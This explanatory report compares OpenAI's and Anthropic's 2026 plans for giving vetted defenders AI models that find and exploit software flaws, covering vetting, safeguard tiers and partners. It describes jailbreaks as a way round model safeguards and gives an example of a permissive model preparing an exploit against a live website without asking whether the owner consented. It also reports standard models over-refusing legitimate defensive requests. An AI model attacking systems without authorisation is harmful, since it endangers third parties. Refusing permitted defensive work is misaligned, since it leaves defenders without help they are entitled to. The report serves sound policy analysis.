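# Who should get AI models that can find and exploit software flaws: OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposing plans of April 2026

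## What the two companies announced in April 2026

In April 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI set out plans for distributing AI models that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations it chose and withheld it from everyone else. OpenAI offered to loosen the restrictions on its models for thousands of defenders (people who protect computer systems), from volunteers who maintain free programs to the staff of national agencies. By the end of the month it had extended the offer to government at every level. Both companies vet the people who receive their least restricted models, although news reports presented the plans as opposites. They disagree about how many defenders should get access, how soon, and who should decide.

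### From vulnerability to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Hotel door locks run on software, and in 2022 Ian Carroll, Lennert Wouters and other security researchers found a way into Saflok, a keycard system that the Swiss company dormakaba sells. Saflok was used on 3 million doors in 131 countries, according to *Security Vulnerability in Saflok’s RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (Schneier, 2024). The researchers took apart the front-desk software and the device that hotels use to program the locks, and they found weaknesses in dormakaba's encryption and in the cards' radio system. To open a door, they still had to build an exploit, which is working code or steps that use a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Their exploit was a pair of forged keycards that opened a lock when tapped on it one after the other.

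Security workers call a flaw a zero-day while the product's maker does not know about it and no fix exists. The researchers told dormakaba privately, which gave the company time to develop a fix before others learned of the problem. In ordinary software, such a fix is called a patch. Installing it was slow because hotels had to update or replace every lock, reissue every card and upgrade their front-desk systems. When the researchers went public in March 2024, hotels had updated or replaced only 36% of the locks, the electronics site Hackster reported in *A Vulnerability in Hotel RFID Door Locks Opens All Rooms*. Nobody had confirmed a criminal use of the flaw by then, but The Hacker News (2024) noted that the researchers could not rule one out, partly because the flaw could make a lock's log record the wrong card.

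A burglar would have taken the same steps as Carroll and Wouters until they told dormakaba what they had found. Security workers call such a skill dual-use because it can serve defence or attack, depending on what the person does with the result.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account by Anthropic's own researchers, explains how the flaw worked. When two computers exchange data, one tells the other which stretches of it have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each stretch was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker anywhere on the internet could send an absurd starting number and make the system write to an empty memory address and crash. Anthropic reported the flaw, and the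 repair added a check on the starting number. The software developer Simon Willison traced the repair to March 25 in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the "patch gap", the time between a patch's release and its installation, dangerous.

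Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Defenders also use exploits, both to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix ahead of others and to test whether the patch holds. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit one unaided. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not train Mythos Preview specifically to close that gap, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. If they are right, a developer will find it hard to build a model that is useful only for defense, and will have to control who uses the model or what it will do.

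### April in order

OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) in February 2026. The programme loosens a model's safeguards for people who verify their identity. These safeguards are refusals trained into the model, automatic filters ("classifiers") that block risky requests, and monitoring of use.

On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model defensively. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and states that over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. (Several news reports gave the total as about 40, which leaves out the named partners.) In the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on the developer's tests, Anthropic explained that it was withholding the model from general release largely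 because of its skill at cybersecurity.

OpenAI responded a week later. On April 14, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, and said it would expand TAC to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. US government agencies were not yet among them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program with new GPT 5.4 Cyber* reported that OpenAI's officials avoided comparing the new model with Mythos but reminded reporters that TAC was the older programme. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, came closer to criticism when he said that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers."

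On April 16 OpenAI named the first 17 companies and organisations in the expanded programme. It briefed US officials on April 21, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued there that its approach would let organisations such as local water utilities use advanced tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear to promote Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

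On April 29 OpenAI published a nine-page action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which argues for equipping trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that TAC would now admit vetted users from federal agencies down to local offices. The next day the company began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a newer permissive model, to the federal government and to defenders of critical systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026).

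### The contrast in the press and in the documents

CNN's Hadas Gold, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels of government*, called OpenAI's expansion "a sharp contrast to rival Anthropic" and wrote that OpenAI wanted "to throw the doors wide open". The trade site Help Net Security, in *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, also contrasted OpenAI's wish to expand access with Anthropic's "more cautious stance". OpenAI had invited this comparison by opening its plan with a choice between its own approach and one that limits these systems to "a very small number of approved partners", which most readers in April 2026 would have recognized as Anthropic's.

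The two plans do differ, but OpenAI's is not "wide open". OpenAI wrote in the same plan that the right framework was "neither unrestricted release" nor confinement to a few selected organisations, and it called its alternative "controlled acceleration". Vetting and monitoring would become stricter for more powerful or permissive models, and OpenAI reserved the right to downgrade or remove a user's access. A small hospital or school district would mostly not run the models itself, but would benefit through a security firm or government programme that did. Gold's article itself mentions that users need verification and approval, and TechInformed's description of a plan for "trusted defenders under tighter access controls" is about right.

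Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but in the same paragraph it gave its eventual goal as "to enable our users to safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", for security and for everything else such models can do. It said that it first needed safeguards good enough to catch the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try out new ones on a less risky model. Gold also reported that Anthropic wanted a slower approach in order to slow an arms race, but the Glasswing announcement does not contain that argument. Anthropic called the project "an urgent attempt" to put the model to defensive use and expected other developers to have similar capabilities soon, a prediction that OpenAI made in almost the same words.

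The two programmes shared members. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were Anthropic launch partners and also appear on OpenAI's list in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's best security tools still required an extra application form, which did not feel "particularly different" to him from Glasswing. He was not against restricting access, and had called Anthropic's caution reasonable a week earlier.

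The plans still differ in scale and in how each company chose who got access. Anthropic picked organisations whose software many people depend on. OpenAI wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate, because it did not think a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But OpenAI still wrote the criteria and reviewed the applications for its most permissive model. Comparing OpenAI's thousands with Anthropic's 50 is also misleading because the two groups were not receiving the same kind of thing.

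### Capability and permissiveness

A model's capability is what it can do, and its permissiveness is how much of that it will do when asked. A developer can change a model's permissiveness while leaving its capability almost untouched, and this is mostly what OpenAI did with its security models.

OpenAI illustrated this on May 7 in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), using a publicly known vulnerability in React, a common toolkit for building websites. A user asks for a working exploit to test a repair. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. For a user with TAC approval, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it against. When the user then asks to run the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even with TAC approval, but GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. OpenAI stated that it did not intend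 this first version of the Cyber model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to score higher on every security test. OpenAI had made the earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber less likely to refuse requests and had also added some abilities, including the analysis of finished programs without their source code.

Mythos Preview, by contrast, was a new and stronger model. The British government's AI Security Institute called it "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic did not let the public use it, even behind strong safeguards, and gave access only to a small group of partners. According to the system card, Anthropic used filters to monitor for clearly prohibited uses such as computer worms, high-risk work such as exploit development, and everyday work such as vulnerability detection, but it blocked none of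 these because it trusted the partners. In future models for general release, it planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk work.

Most of the thousands of participants in OpenAI's plan were getting fewer refusals from a model the public already had, while the 50 in Anthropic's were getting a model nobody else could use. An attacker who wanted the full skill of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 could open an ordinary account and look for a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. To reach Mythos Preview, an attacker would first have to compromise Anthropic or one of its partners. OpenAI wrote on April 14 that its current safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad deployment of its current models, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for stronger models. Anthropic thought its own safeguards were not yet good enough for a model like Mythos. This looks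 like the sharpest disagreement between the companies that month, and CNN and Help Net Security did not mention it in their coverage.

The AI Security Institute ran GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had by then released to the public with safeguards, completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Ten runs are too few to rank the two, but the withheld model and the public one had similar results on this test.

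### Five questions of fact

Much of the quarrel turns on matters that evidence can settle, at least in part.

- How large was the step in capability from the models already on sale to Mythos Preview? If it was small, Anthropic kept little out of attackers' hands by withholding the model.
- How soon would other developers match it, including those who release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control? Both companies expected the capability to spread, and neither put a date on it in its April announcements. A head start for 50 organisations is worth a good deal more if it lasts a year than if it lasts a month.
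- How fast do attackers move? OpenAI rested its case for speed on the claim that criminals already use AI and can do real harm with mid-range models.
- Does vetting work? Both plans depend on keeping the wrong people out, and OpenAI's has to do it for far more users.
- Does finding flaws get them fixed? When Anthropic announced Glasswing, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had turned up, according to Carlini and colleagues.

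## OpenAI's case: equip many vetted defenders quickly

OpenAI made its fullest case for broad access in its action plan of April 29, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, but the core argument predates its dispute with Anthropic. On February 5, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company predicted that many developers would soon offer models with strong security skills, including open-weight ones. It wanted defenders to have its own best models first. The April plan turned that product decision into a proposal for governments.

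### The argument of the action plan

In the plan, OpenAI reasons roughly as follows:

1. The capability will spread. Rival developers pick up each other's methods and open-source models keep improving, so a few American companies will not have it to themselves for long.
2. Criminals already gain from AI. They use it for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), for scouting targets and for developing malware, and a mid-range model is good enough to do real harm.
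3. The systems they attack are weak. Many organisations run old software that its makers no longer support, install patches irregularly and depend on open-source components with vulnerabilities of their own.
4. Defence is the work of many separate organisations, among them government agencies, banks, software makers, cloud companies and security firms.
5. Trusted defenders therefore need the best available models before attackers adapt, while the United States and its allies still have a lead.

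Withholding the best model prevents only part of the harm if criminals can already do harm with ordinary ones, and it leaves most defenders with weaker tools. If attackers will soon have the same capability, defenders can benefit from their lead only by using it now. Both premises could turn out false, and OpenAI gave no figures for either in the plan.

The poor state of the systems supports OpenAI's urgency, but it also weakens the argument somewhat, because an organisation that leaves finished patches uninstalled for months does not mainly need a better way of finding flaws. OpenAI expects AI to speed up patching as well as discovery, but the claim about patching is probably harder to establish.

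On May 7, OpenAI described a "security flywheel" to explain why it would equip many organisations and not just a few important ones. Researchers find a flaw and report it with a working demonstration. Companies that check software components keep the flawed code out of new products. Monitoring firms look for signs that somebody is exploiting the flaw in existing products, and network companies block likely attacks while customers are still installing the patch. A small group of well-chosen companies could in principle protect most users, because everyone who installs a patch from Apple or Microsoft benefits, but a software maker can do little of the checking, monitoring and blocking itself.

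That is a good explanation of why giving access only to software makers would leave gaps, but a weaker argument for admitting thousands of individuals. OpenAI supported it with endorsements from companies such as Cisco, Intel and Snyk, not with results. On April 14 OpenAI did report that Codex Security, a separate product that scans code and proposes repairs, had contributed to fixes for over 3,000 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. It did not attribute those fixes to a permissive model.

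### Controlled acceleration, and who receives the models

OpenAI calls quick but supervised release "controlled acceleration". Under this approach, a company must accept more duties as its access grows, including making legal attestations and reporting abuse. TechInformed described participation as more like monitored privileged access than an ordinary software subscription.

OpenAI groups its proposals under five "pillars". Its plan differs from Anthropic's in the first, "democratizing cyber defense", which concerns who gets the models.

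Government defenders come first on OpenAI's list. They include national security agencies, public health systems, emergency management agencies and the offices that pay out benefits. Before it published the plan, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber at the Washington briefing on April 21 to about 50 federal staff, most of whom oversee everyday security tasks, and it was also working with state governments on access, according to Axios. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. By August OpenAI had added separate terms for government access, under which a contractor may use the models to support an approved public mission but not for its own corporate security. In September, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced free licences and half-price usage for federal, state, local and tribal governments, along with wider access for their defenders.

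Among businesses, OpenAI gives priority to those whose work protects thousands or millions of other people, such as security platforms, the largest cloud providers and companies that guard the software supply chain. It also planned to favour certain sectors, starting with finance. Anthropic chose its partners for similar reasons, and the two companies differ here mainly in how many businesses they give access to.

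Small hospitals, school districts, water utilities and towns are a harder case. OpenAI intends to reach them through intermediaries, including managed security service providers (firms that run security for other organisations), industry bodies, security vendors and programmes supported by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

OpenAI's rules fit this route poorly. Its help page *Trusted Access for Cyber*, from early June, forbids customers to resell their access, build it into products or extend it to outside users. A managed security firm could perhaps have its own staff test a hospital's systems, since the rules allow work on systems that a user is explicitly authorised to test. But it could not hand the model to the hospital or build it into the hospital's paid service. TechInformed also warned that the intermediaries take on much of the burden of oversight. They are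 attractive targets too, because they often hold remote access to many clients at once. TechInformed cited a report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of remote-management tools made up 26% of detections.

The last group is allied governments. OpenAI promised to extend the programme to "trusted democratic allies" over time but did not specify which governments it meant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. The first candidates were members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Axios reported that OpenAI began briefing them in the week of April 21 so that it could vet them and sign them up.

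### The other four pillars

The second pillar is coordination. Attackers spread their work over several models, accounts and platforms, so each AI company sees only a fragment of what they do. OpenAI therefore wants developers to share signs of abuse through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. It also asks governments to run a hub where AI and cloud companies can exchange warnings in real time, and to help decide which sectors and public services to prioritize.

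The third pillar aims to stop thieves from copying the model's files, since vetting users achieves little if they can. OpenAI lists tighter limits on which of its employees can reach sensitive systems, closer monitoring of those who can, and security testing by outside organisations. It also wants to prevent distillation, in which somebody trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

The fourth pillar concerns control after release. OpenAI adds slower monitoring to its real-time filters, comparing suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers. This can expose a hijacked account that the filters missed. If the danger rises, OpenAI can block more requests, cut a user's quota, make the user sign in again or take access away.

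The fifth pillar is for the general public. OpenAI says ChatGPT users send over 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. The company promised them better account security and simpler advice.

Much of this is a statement of intent. OpenAI set no target for how many hospitals, utilities or local governments the programme should reach and no deadline for reaching them, so outsiders have no agreed way to measure whether the plan is succeeding.

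### Who should choose the defenders

Sasha Baker of OpenAI told Gold that the company did not believe it alone should decide "who gets access" to its tools or which uses matter most. She also wanted help to go to everyone who needs it, not only to "the Fortune 50" and other companies that can afford it. She said that OpenAI would take guidance from the White House on how AI companies should take part.

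OpenAI called central selection impractical as well as inappropriate. A company can choose 50 partners by discussion, but it cannot choose among thousands of applicants that way.

Baker's position is reasonable as an aim, but it does not describe how the programme worked in its first months. OpenAI decided who passed, even when the applicant was a federal agency. One of the factors listed on its June help page is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. An identity check cannot establish that, and assessing it resembles the judgement that Anthropic made in choosing its partners. By August the terms for organisations also let OpenAI suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund.

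Even an objective, automated test can reject a legitimate defender. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, support told a rejected applicant that staff could not override or explain the result, and that the process allowed no retries or appeals. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders may use the most advanced tools.

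Baker was closer to Anthropic on timing than the public quarrel suggests. At a conference in April, shortly after the Glasswing announcement, she discussed a coming OpenAI model nicknamed "Spud", which the company released to the public as GPT-5.5 later that month. She wanted defenders to have a chance, as the model became widely available, to understand it and perhaps use it to patch serious vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). Glasswing is also based on giving defenders a head start.

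### How Trusted Access for Cyber works

OpenAI launched TAC with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack, but it tightened its safeguards as a precaution.

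Stricter safeguards hinder honest work. OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may own the code and want to fix it, or may want to break into someone else's system, but the request reads the same either way. According to Axios, some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models refused such questions. TAC supplies the missing information about who is asking and why.

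In April, Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* described different entry routes for individuals and organisations. Individuals verify their identity on the ChatGPT website. Willison noted that this requires a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes. Organisations applied through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI later added a form that asks about the organisation and how it intends to use the models. The person who submits the form must also pass an ID check.

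An organisation also takes on legal duties. The August version of OpenAI's terms requires it to keep its answers up to date, limit access to staff who need it and report suspected misuse immediately. If someone breaks the rules with its credentials and a third party suffers damage, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual caps on its liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to agree to this. Such terms give a bank or a security firm a strong reason to police its employees, though they would do little to deter a criminal who applied under a false name.

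Approval is not automatic, and applicants who pass do not all receive the same thing. In April the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber. By May 7, OpenAI had three levels of access:

- GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, for the general public.
- GPT-5.5 with TAC, for verified defenders. At this level the filters block fewer requests, and users can get help with most defensive work, such as judging how serious a flaw is, studying malware or checking that a patch works.
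- GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI meant it for jobs in which a defender has to behave like an attacker, such as penetration testing, where a client hires specialists to break into its systems.

The Cyber model requires a separate approval, and a customer cannot secure it simply by signing a contract with OpenAI.

Safeguards still block everyone with trusted access from stealing passwords and other credentials, deploying malware, and attacking third parties' systems. They also block help with hiding from a victim's monitoring or keeping long-term access to a victim's system. Axios reported that the permissive model would also block credential theft and malware writing.

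Verified accounts become more valuable to thieves as they gain capabilities. From June 1, OpenAI required individual members who used its most capable and permissive models to turn on the setting announced in its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). The setting replaces the password with a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device) or a physical security key, so phishing messages have no password to capture. It also turns off account recovery by email and text message, shortens login sessions and alerts the user to each new login. A user who loses every key and backup is locked out, because OpenAI's support staff cannot restore the account. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resist phishing. According to its troubleshooting page, OpenAI later required individuals to have a hardware security key by October 1 to keep their access.

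OpenAI is also wary of uses it cannot see. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their prompts or the model's answers and so cannot review them later. Others reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who the user is or what the request is for. On April 14 OpenAI warned that access to permissive models might be limited in both situations. This is a drawback for defenders, because organisations with the most sensitive systems often have the strongest reasons to want no records kept. The August terms did, however, provide for customers who used TAC through Amazon's cloud service.

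### One published flaw at three levels

The React example from OpenAI's May 7 post consists of two linked requests, and OpenAI did not print every level's answer to both.

| Access level | Write an exploit for the published flaw | Try it on a live website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard | Declined | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with TAC | Agreed | Declined |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not shown | Agreed |

OpenAI's post gives two versions of the standard model's refusal. In one, the model itself declines, and in the other, a filter flags the conversation and points the user to TAC. When GPT-5.5 with TAC refused the second request, it proposed a way to check the user's own systems without attacking them.

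GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on the live site, but the successful result in its reply came from a practice server, so the example does not show a break-in at a real website. It does show how much OpenAI relies on vetting at this level. The user gives a web address without saying who owns the site or whether the owner has agreed to a test. An attack on someone else's system would break OpenAI's rules, but a hired tester or an intruder could write the same request, and in the printed exchange the model does not ask which the user is. OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty in the same post, writing that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

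### How democratic the programme was

OpenAI's plan was about "democratizing" defence, but its most permissive models went to few people. According to RTTNews' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber To Rival Anthropic's Mythos*, GPT-5.4-Cyber reached only a few hundred users at first, although OpenAI intended to extend it to thousands. Its successor began as a limited preview. AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*, which credits its reporting to TechCrunch, notes that Altman had criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos before OpenAI restricted its own model.

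The first partners were not small organisations either. Of the 17 that OpenAI named on April 16, eight are large banks or investment firms, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Most of the others are technology or security companies, and none is a hospital, school district or water utility. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing bodies in the United States and Britain, but to evaluate the model and its safeguards, not for defence.

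OpenAI did more for smaller defenders through its grants, which matter because these models are expensive to run. It had committed $10 million in credits for its models. The first recipients were Socket and Semgrep, which help developers avoid flawed or malicious components, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which employ specialists in finding vulnerabilities. All four are security businesses, so a utility or a volunteer developer would benefit only indirectly. A separate scheme for volunteers, Codex for Open Source, had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 projects by mid-April.

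OpenAI answers the charge of exclusivity by saying that it never promised everyone the same permissions. On April 16 it wrote that defensive tools should reach people broadly, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It recommended GPT-5.5 with TAC to most defenders and expected that level to cover the great majority of their work. They would miss little without GPT-5.5-Cyber, since its first version differed mainly in being more permissive.

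This reply largely succeeds for the spring of 2026. The middle level was open to far more people than Glasswing was, and it gave them useful help that the public version refused. "Democratizing" describes that level reasonably well, but not the Cyber models, for which OpenAI chose a small group much as Anthropic had. OpenAI did not claim that its checks would prevent all misuse, and it states in its later application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect them to.

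The reply depends, however, on the restricted model being no stronger than the one most defenders can use. That stopped being true on June 22, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to a version it called "more permissive and more capable" and kept it for vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This group then had extra capability as well as fewer refusals.

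## Anthropic's case: start with a few and build safeguards first

Like OpenAI, Anthropic expected strong security skills to spread soon to other developers' models, but it wanted to equip fewer defenders first. Most of its reasons appear in two documents from April 7, the announcement of Project Glasswing and the technical account by Carlini and colleagues.

### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

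1. Mythos Preview is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.
2. Anthropic does not yet have safeguards good enough to offer such a model to the public.
3. A fairly small number of organisations build or maintain the software that makes up much of the world's shared attack surface, meaning the code that an attacker could try against many different victims.
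4. Other developers will soon have similar models, and some of them may be less careful.
5. Those organisations should therefore get the model first and use the time to find and fix flaws in their software.

The first premise is mainly about exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at writing them was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release. They were most worried that it could turn a flaw into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those blocks into a complete attack. It could also do this for beginners. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely, left it running overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. Until then, a shortage of experts had protected much flawed software.

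OpenAI disputed the second premise, at least for its own models. Anthropic withheld the model on its own judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, did not require this, as Anthropic noted in the system card. Under that policy, the card assesses risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, but not from cyberattacks. A voluntary decision can still be a good one, but outsiders had no published standard to check it against, and the policy did not bind Anthropic to do the same with its next model.

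Anthropic gave no measurement to support the third premise. It wrote that its partners' systems make up "a very large portion" of the shared attack surface, which is plausible for a group that includes Apple, Google and Microsoft.

The fourth premise is that the time to fix flaws is limited. On May 5, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that other AI companies were one to three months behind and Chinese models perhaps six to 12, according to *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amodei said this was roughly the time available to fix the flaws the model had found.

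Carlini and colleagues compared language models with fuzzers to explain why they thought the first months mattered so much. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When they first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did, but fuzzers eventually became a standard defensive tool. The researchers expected the same of language models, because developers would use them to remove flaws before releasing new code. In the short term, though, they thought attackers could gain more if AI companies released their models carelessly.

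*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends this reasoning to the extreme case in which defenders find every vulnerability first, which would leave attackers with no zero-days. It also raises the main doubt, that each new generation of models might keep finding more elaborate flaws. Developers would then have to give defenders a new head start with every stronger model.

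### Project Glasswing as launched

Anthropic named twelve organisations in the project: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It did not name the more than 40 others, which could scan their own code and open-source code. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this a "differential access program".

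The terms restricted participants to cybersecurity work, although Mythos Preview was a general model that could also write ordinary software or help with research. Anthropic expected participants to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without the source code, secure endpoints (the laptops, phones and other devices on a network) and run penetration tests. OpenAI later offered GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing too.

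Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In one of Anthropic's own searches, Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen lesser findings. (The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.) At $20,000 each, $100 million would pay for 5,000 such searches, or about 100 for each of 50 organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote.

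Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that these searches would cover, and they would have to deal with the results. Anthropic donated $4 million to help them: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on open-source security, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers could also apply for access to the model through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source. The credits, worth up to 25 times as much as the donations, could pay for drafting patches as well as finding flaws, but a maintainer would still have to check and release each patch.

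Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days (by July 6) on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose. It also planned to work with security organisations on recommendations for how companies should report flaws, update software and automate patching.

Anthropic suggested that, in the medium term, an independent body with members from business and government "might be the ideal home" for such projects. This could have addressed the complaint that one company was deciding who could defend themselves. But Anthropic did not say who would set up the body or pay for it, or whether it would choose who received future models.

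### From a weaker model to general release

While its partners looked for flaws, Anthropic planned to work on new safeguards and introduce them with its next Claude Opus model, which it considered less dangerous than Mythos Preview. If a filter failed, an attacker would get help only from the weaker model, and Anthropic could repair the filter before relying on it for a stronger one. Ordinary customers' use would also show Anthropic which legitimate requests the filter blocked by mistake. Security professionals whose work was blocked could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program. Once the safeguards worked well enough, Anthropic would make Mythos-class models generally available.

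The verification programme resembles OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and the companies differed mainly in the order of the steps. OpenAI was already widening access to its permissive models while still improving its safeguards. Anthropic wanted to see its safeguards work on a weaker model before offering the stronger one to the public.

A trial on a weaker model is sensible, but it may give too favourable a result. Attackers have less reason to spend weeks on a jailbreak if the model is poor at writing exploits, so a filter that withstands casual attempts might fail once people know it protects a more capable model. Anthropic also published no test that the safeguards had to pass and no date for the general release, so only Anthropic could tell when the safeguards were good enough.

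Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* describes the model's limits on users as unprecedented. Many partners had a somewhat longer head start, because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April 7. The partners also kept an advantage in security work after June 9, since the public model's safeguards blocked much of it.

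### The leverage of a shared component

A fix in widely used software protects far more people than the same effort spent on one organisation's private code. This is the best reason for starting with companies like Apple and Microsoft and with open-source maintainers. One way to measure the benefit of a search is to multiply the number of serious flaws fixed by the number of organisations that run the code and by the share of them that install the fix. This counts each flaw once for every organisation that no longer has it.

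Suppose that a team spends $20,000, as Anthropic did on OpenBSD, to search a component that 10,000 organisations use. The team finds only one serious flaw because many people have already examined the code. Only 36% of those organisations install the patch, the same share as the Saflok hotel locks that had been fixed when researchers made that flaw public. A second team spends $20,000 on one company's private code, which few people have ever checked. It finds ten serious flaws, and the company fixes them all. All the numbers except the cost and the 36% are invented, and they deliberately favour the private search.

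| | Shared component | One company's private code |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Serious flaws fixed | 1 | 10 |
| Organisations running the code | 10,000 | 1 |
| Share that install the fix | 36% | 100% |
| Flaws removed, counted per organisation | 3,600 | 10 |
| Cost per flaw removed | $5.56 | $2,000 |

Searching the shared component still removes 360 times as many flaws for the same money. On these assumptions, the private search would be the better investment only if fewer than 28 organisations used the shared component. This supports Anthropic's decision to begin with shared software, though a larger programme might well have started there too.

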